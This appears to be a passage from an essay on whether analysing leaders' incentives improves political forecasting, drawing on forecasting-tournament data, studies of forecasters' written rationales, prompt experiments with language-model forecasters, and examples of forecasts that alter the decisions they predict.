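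The largest improvements came before the researchers taught anyone about power players. The questions and many of the forecasters also changed from year to year, so this doesn't show that the political advice did harm. But the headline result, that an hour of training improves forecasts, isn't evidence that thinking about incentives helps.

The benefit was also clearer among people who came back for another year. Returning forecasters with training did 13% better than those without it in year two, and 9% better in year three. Among newcomers the differences were 10%, 3% and 7% in years two to four, and none was statistically significant. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, later compared trained and untrained newcomers from the same three years, 413 people in all, using a different measure of accuracy, and found almost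 no difference. People may need practice before the training helps. The trained people who chose to return may also have differed from the untrained people who did, which random assignment at the start can't prevent.

### The principles forecasters ticked

In year four, trained forecasters who explained a forecast could tick boxes to show which of the ten principles they had used. Chang and colleagues then compared the accuracy of forecasts with different boxes ticked. The table gives some results. The scores are standardised to allow for question difficulty, so they aren't on the scale from 0 to 2, but lower is still better.

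| Principle ticked | Explanations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 580 | 0.17 |
| Mathematical and statistical models | 453 | 0.26 |
| Know the power players and their preferences | 1,506 | 0.36 |
| None | 2,087 | 0.37 |
| Norms and protocols of institutions | 847 | 0.44 |
| Other perspectives | 531 | 0.63 |
| Post-mortem analysis | 88 | 1.04 |

Forecasters who ticked "comparison classes" (reference classes) were significantly more accurate. Those who ticked "know the power players" did about as well as those who ticked nothing, and the link with accuracy was far from significant (p = 0.68). Those who ticked "other perspectives" scored significantly worse.

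These scores don't establish that forecasters should stop thinking about incentives and count past cases instead, because the circumstances in which people use a method may also affect their scores. Forecasts with the post-mortem box ticked had by far the worst scores, though nobody thinks that reviewing past mistakes makes people worse at forecasting. Chang and colleagues suggest that people usually write a post-mortem after a forecast has gone badly. Similarly, a forecaster may write about power players mainly when there are no good past cases to count. Standardising the scores allows for questions that everyone found hard, but not for why people answered the same question in different ways.

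The box also doesn't separate people who thought about incentives from people who didn't. On a question about whether Russia would intervene in Syria, nearly everyone would have considered what Vladimir Putin wanted, whichever boxes they ticked. If all the forecasters on a question consider the same incentive, they may all be more accurate as a result, but comparing them with each other won't show that improvement.

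Ticked boxes are a poor record of what forecasters wrote, let alone what they thought. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues trained software to detect comparison classes in forecasters' explanations. Its results correlated at only 0.29 with the forecasters' ticks. They correlated at 0.33 with accuracy, compared with 0.15 for the ticks. If the ticks missed half of the link between comparison classes and accuracy, they could also miss a modest link between power players and accuracy.

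The guidelines described the "other perspectives" principle as a way to catch blind spots, such as revolutions and new technologies, that upset expectations. Its poor result is therefore little evidence against imagining a leader's point of view, although that method, called role thinking, did badly in Green and Armstrong's experiments.

The tick-box results make it unlikely that simply mentioning powerful people and their preferences gives a forecaster a large advantage over others on the same question, but they can't show that incentive analysis is useless. To learn more, researchers would have to randomly assign some forecasters to analyse incentives, some to count past cases and some to do both, and give them all the same questions about leaders' decisions.

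### What forecasters write

Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues illustrate the choice with a 2019 question about whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range missile between 20 June and 30 September. One forecaster wrote that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths to get attention when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known launch of this kind was in 2017.

North Korea fired only shorter-range missiles that summer, then tested a medium-range one on 2 October, two days after the deadline. The first forecaster may have understood Kim well, but a leader's wish for attention doesn't indicate when he will launch a missile. A count of past launches can at least give a rough rate per month.

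In the four tournaments, forecasters whose explanations contained more comparison classes tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.32), as did those who weighed conflicting considerations (0.28). Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues accept that a shrewd insight into an unusual leader will sometimes beat a crude comparison, but they think comparisons work better in the long run.

Karvetski, Huang and colleagues have since looked for 60 patterns of reasoning in 55,463 explanations from the same tournaments, using GPT-4o to score each one. Causal reasoning appeared in 77% of explanations and statistical reasoning in only 19%. None of the 60 patterns was reasoning about incentives as such, but several come close:

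- **Dispositional factors**, such as a leader's character.
- **Second-level reasoning**, which considers how others will respond to an action.
- **Abstract reasoning**, which concentrates on goals and on why something would happen.

The researchers then used a statistical method that keeps only the patterns that help to predict accuracy once the others are known. It dropped the first two and kept abstract reasoning and causal reasoning, both with small negative weights, although causal reasoning on its own wasn't associated with worse forecasts. Stronger signs of a poor forecast included oversimplification, extreme confidence and explanations made up mostly of vague generalities, such as vague claims about what someone intends. Mentioning how much time was left before the deadline was a sign of a better forecast.

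Incentives don't clearly belong to any one of these patterns, because a forecaster could use the word for part of a leader's situation, such as an election next month, or part of their character, such as a craving for attention. The results suggest that vagueness and overconfidence harm accuracy more than the subject of the reasoning does. The results are also correlations from the same tournaments as Chang and colleagues' findings, so they don't independently confirm those findings.

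People who read these explanations often rated them highly for the wrong reasons. In year four, other forecasters rated some of them for usefulness. Longer explanations got much higher ratings (a correlation of 0.62 with the square root of the word count), but length had almost no relation to accuracy. Once other features were taken into account, the raters gave almost no weight to extreme confidence. A long, confident account of a president's motives could therefore get high ratings without being any more likely to be right. Readers don't always judge badly, though. In a later study with different questions, their ratings predicted the accuracy of individual forecasts slightly better than GPT-4o's scores did.

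Professional analysts also rely heavily on causal explanations. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared 99 forecasts from 41 US intelligence reports, which assessed in detail what was driving events, with prices on a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies. Participants in the market traded on the same questions using points. The market's probabilities were on average 11 percentage points closer to what happened.

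This was not a clean test of causal reasoning. The reports mostly gave their forecasts in words, so five experienced analysts had to infer probabilities from them. They sometimes read a report months after its publication, when traders in the market had newer information. Traders may also have thought about incentives, or read the same reports. But reading the reports didn't make the five analysts more accurate on average, which is a reason to doubt that a good explanation of events leads directly to a good forecast.

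### AI forecasters

Researchers can give a language model the same question many times and change only the instructions, which is much harder with people. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 extra instructions on four models from 2024, using 100 questions. Telling the models to start from base rates improved their Brier scores by 0.011 on the 0-to-1 version of the scale, and telling them to think about how often similar events happen improved the scores by 0.014. Neither gain was statistically significant.

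Two instructions made a significant difference, and both made the forecasts worse. One asked for Bayesian reasoning and raised the average score by 0.030 (higher scores are worse). The forecasts moved further from 50%, so the models may have treated weak evidence as strong, which would be a mistake in applying Bayes' rule rather than a flaw in the rule itself.

Schoenegger and colleagues didn't test a prompt telling the models to consider what leaders stood to gain. They did offer the models themselves incentives, including a tip, but this didn't help. Many of their questions also concerned things no leader decides, such as the temperature at a French airport. The experiment would be easy to repeat with current models and questions about leaders' decisions.

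A model's mistakes may have more to do with how it weighs incentives than with whether it identifies them. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), one model graded the reasoning of others. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash got the same marks for extracting evidence, but their marks for combining it differed by almost a full point, out of a maximum of 4. Human graders gave similar marks on a sample of 170 forecasts. However, these grades measure how sound the reasoning looks, and none of the five grading categories was about incentives.

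A model's explanation may not show what produced its forecast. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), a study of football predictions, sorted 1,456 explanations by the factors they mentioned, such as injuries and recent form. It warns that mentioning a factor doesn't show that the factor influenced the forecast. People can also decide first and find reasons afterwards. With a model, a researcher could check by changing the incentive. If the forecast stays the same when the leader's next election moves from next month to three years away, the model isn't using the election, even if its explanation mentions it.

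### Overestimating self-interest

Thinking about incentives might not help, because people exaggerate how much self-interest matters. The psychologists Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner found this in four studies reported in 1998. For example, students greatly overestimated how much a payment would increase their peers' willingness to give blood. A year later, Chip Heath found that people expect others to care more about pay and job security than they themselves do, and less about things like learning something new.

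Leaders may be more self-interested than students, at least about their jobs, because people who don't much want power are less likely to win and keep it. But the studies of real leaders also suggest that incentives have limited effects. Brazilian mayors who could stand again were less corrupt than those who couldn't, but the difference was much smaller than you would expect if they cared only about re-election.

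A forecaster can be right about the direction of an incentive and still lose accuracy by exaggerating it. On the scale from 0 to 2, the average cost of a wrong probability is

2 × (forecast − true probability)².

Suppose the base rate for a decision is 20% and an incentive raises its true probability to 30%. A forecaster who ignores the incentive and says 20% has an expected Brier score that is worse by 2 × 0.1², or 0.02, than if they had said 30%. A forecaster who thinks the incentive is decisive and says 60% does worse by 2 × 0.3², or 0.18. A forecast of 40% scores the same on average as one of 20%. In general, adjusting for an incentive improves the average score only if the forecaster moves less than twice as far as the evidence warrants.

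Forecasts with the "know the power players" box ticked were about as accurate as those with no box ticked. If exaggerating self-interest were the only effect, they should have been less accurate. Some forecasters may have gained from adjusting for incentives while others adjusted too far, but the tournament data don't record how much each forecaster adjusted, so this explanation remains a guess.

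### A motive for every outcome

Incentives also make it easy to explain any decision after it has been made. Suppose a finance minister faces a revolt in her party over a tax rise. If she drops it, an observer can say she wanted to save her job. If she refuses, the observer can say she wanted to look strong; if she delays, that she was buying time; and if she resigns, that she was preparing to run for the leadership. All four explanations are plausible, so an observer who waits for her decision before choosing one will never be proved wrong.

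A forecaster can make an incentive explanation fit a decision by changing the incentive after seeing what was decided. The forecaster can switch from voters to party members, from this year to the next decade, or from money to reputation. An explanation such as "she did it for her career" doesn't help with forecasting if it fits every outcome equally well.

To make a forecast testable, a forecaster should write down which incentive matters, which option it favours, and when its effect should appear or disappear. Suppose a government keeps an expensive fuel subsidy before an election. The forecast "The government wants to please voters, so it will be careful with the subsidy" is compatible with almost anything the government does. A testable forecast would be "The government is keeping the subsidy to win this election, so there is a 50% chance that it will cut the subsidy within three months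 of winning."

It also needs a rival explanation. Perhaps the governing party believes in the subsidy, in which case the chance of a cut in those three months might be 10%. Suppose the forecaster starts with even odds between the two explanations. The odds of the electoral explanation rise to 5 to 1 (about 83%) if the government makes the cut, and fall to 5 to 9 (about 36%) if it doesn't.

This works because the election removes the incentive on a known date while most other things stay the same. Researchers have used term limits and the vesting dates of executives' shares in the same way. When there is no such date, a forecaster can set a threshold in advance, such as the party falling below 30% in the polls.

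Forecasters can also test whether thinking about incentives improves their own accuracy. They write down a probability based on past cases before considering the leader's motives, write down a second probability afterward, and score both. If the difference between the two Brier scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions, a forecaster would need about 125 questions for an 80% chance of detecting an average improvement of 0.05, and nearly 800 for an improvement of 0.02.

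### When the forecast changes the decision

On 30 October 2025 Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, held its quarterly earnings call. Users of the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket had bet about $84,000 on which words people would say during it. At the end of the call the chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said he had been following the bets, then read out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3".

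Counting how often those words came up on earlier calls would have given a trader a sensible reference class, but on none of those calls had the chief executive decided to read out the list of bets. Thinking about his incentives wouldn't have helped much either, since he had little to gain beyond a joke. The important facts were that he could see the forecast and could easily change what he said. Most decisions are harder to change than a few words, but the problem would be more serious if a leader, or someone who could influence the leader, had bet money on the outcome.

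A forecast can also change a decision by changing the pressure on the leader. Investors who remembered Donald Trump's tariff pause of April 2025 and expected him to retreat again had less reason to sell when he made the next threat. But if he retreats because prices fall, he has less reason to retreat when investors don't sell.

Suppose share prices fall in proportion to how likely investors think a president is to impose a tariff, from no fall if they are certain he will retreat to 10% if they are certain he will impose it. Suppose also that his chance of retreating is 20% when prices don't move, and rises by eight percentage points for every 1% they fall.

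| Investors' forecast of a retreat | Fall in share prices | Actual chance of a retreat |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 100% |
| 56% | 4.4% | 56% |
| 90% | 1% | 28% |
| 100% | 0% | 20% |

If investors are sure that he will retreat, he probably won't, and if they are sure that he won't retreat, he will. A forecast is accurate only if it puts the chance of a retreat at about 56%. Someone outside the market can treat calm prices both as a sign that investors expect a retreat and as a reason that one is less likely.

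Calm markets may have encouraged Trump to raise tariffs in the summer of 2025. In July, with share prices at a record high, he told NBC News that his tariffs had been well received and pointed to the stock market. Higher tariffs on dozens of countries took effect in August, though some governments had reached agreements with him by then. He might have raised them even without the market's encouragement.

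Forecasts can also cause the outcomes they predict. If a prime minister's allies read that she is about to lose office, some may desert her to be on good terms with her successor, and she may lose office because they left.

Forecasters who advise a government have to account for these effects, which those who work in private can mostly ignore. Anyone who had simply predicted an Indian nuclear test in late 1995 would have been scored as wrong, even if India had intended to go ahead until the United States protested. A better forecast would have given two probabilities, such as 70% if the United States said nothing and 30% if it protested. Only one of the two can be scored in a given case, so it takes many cases to find out whether the advice was any good.
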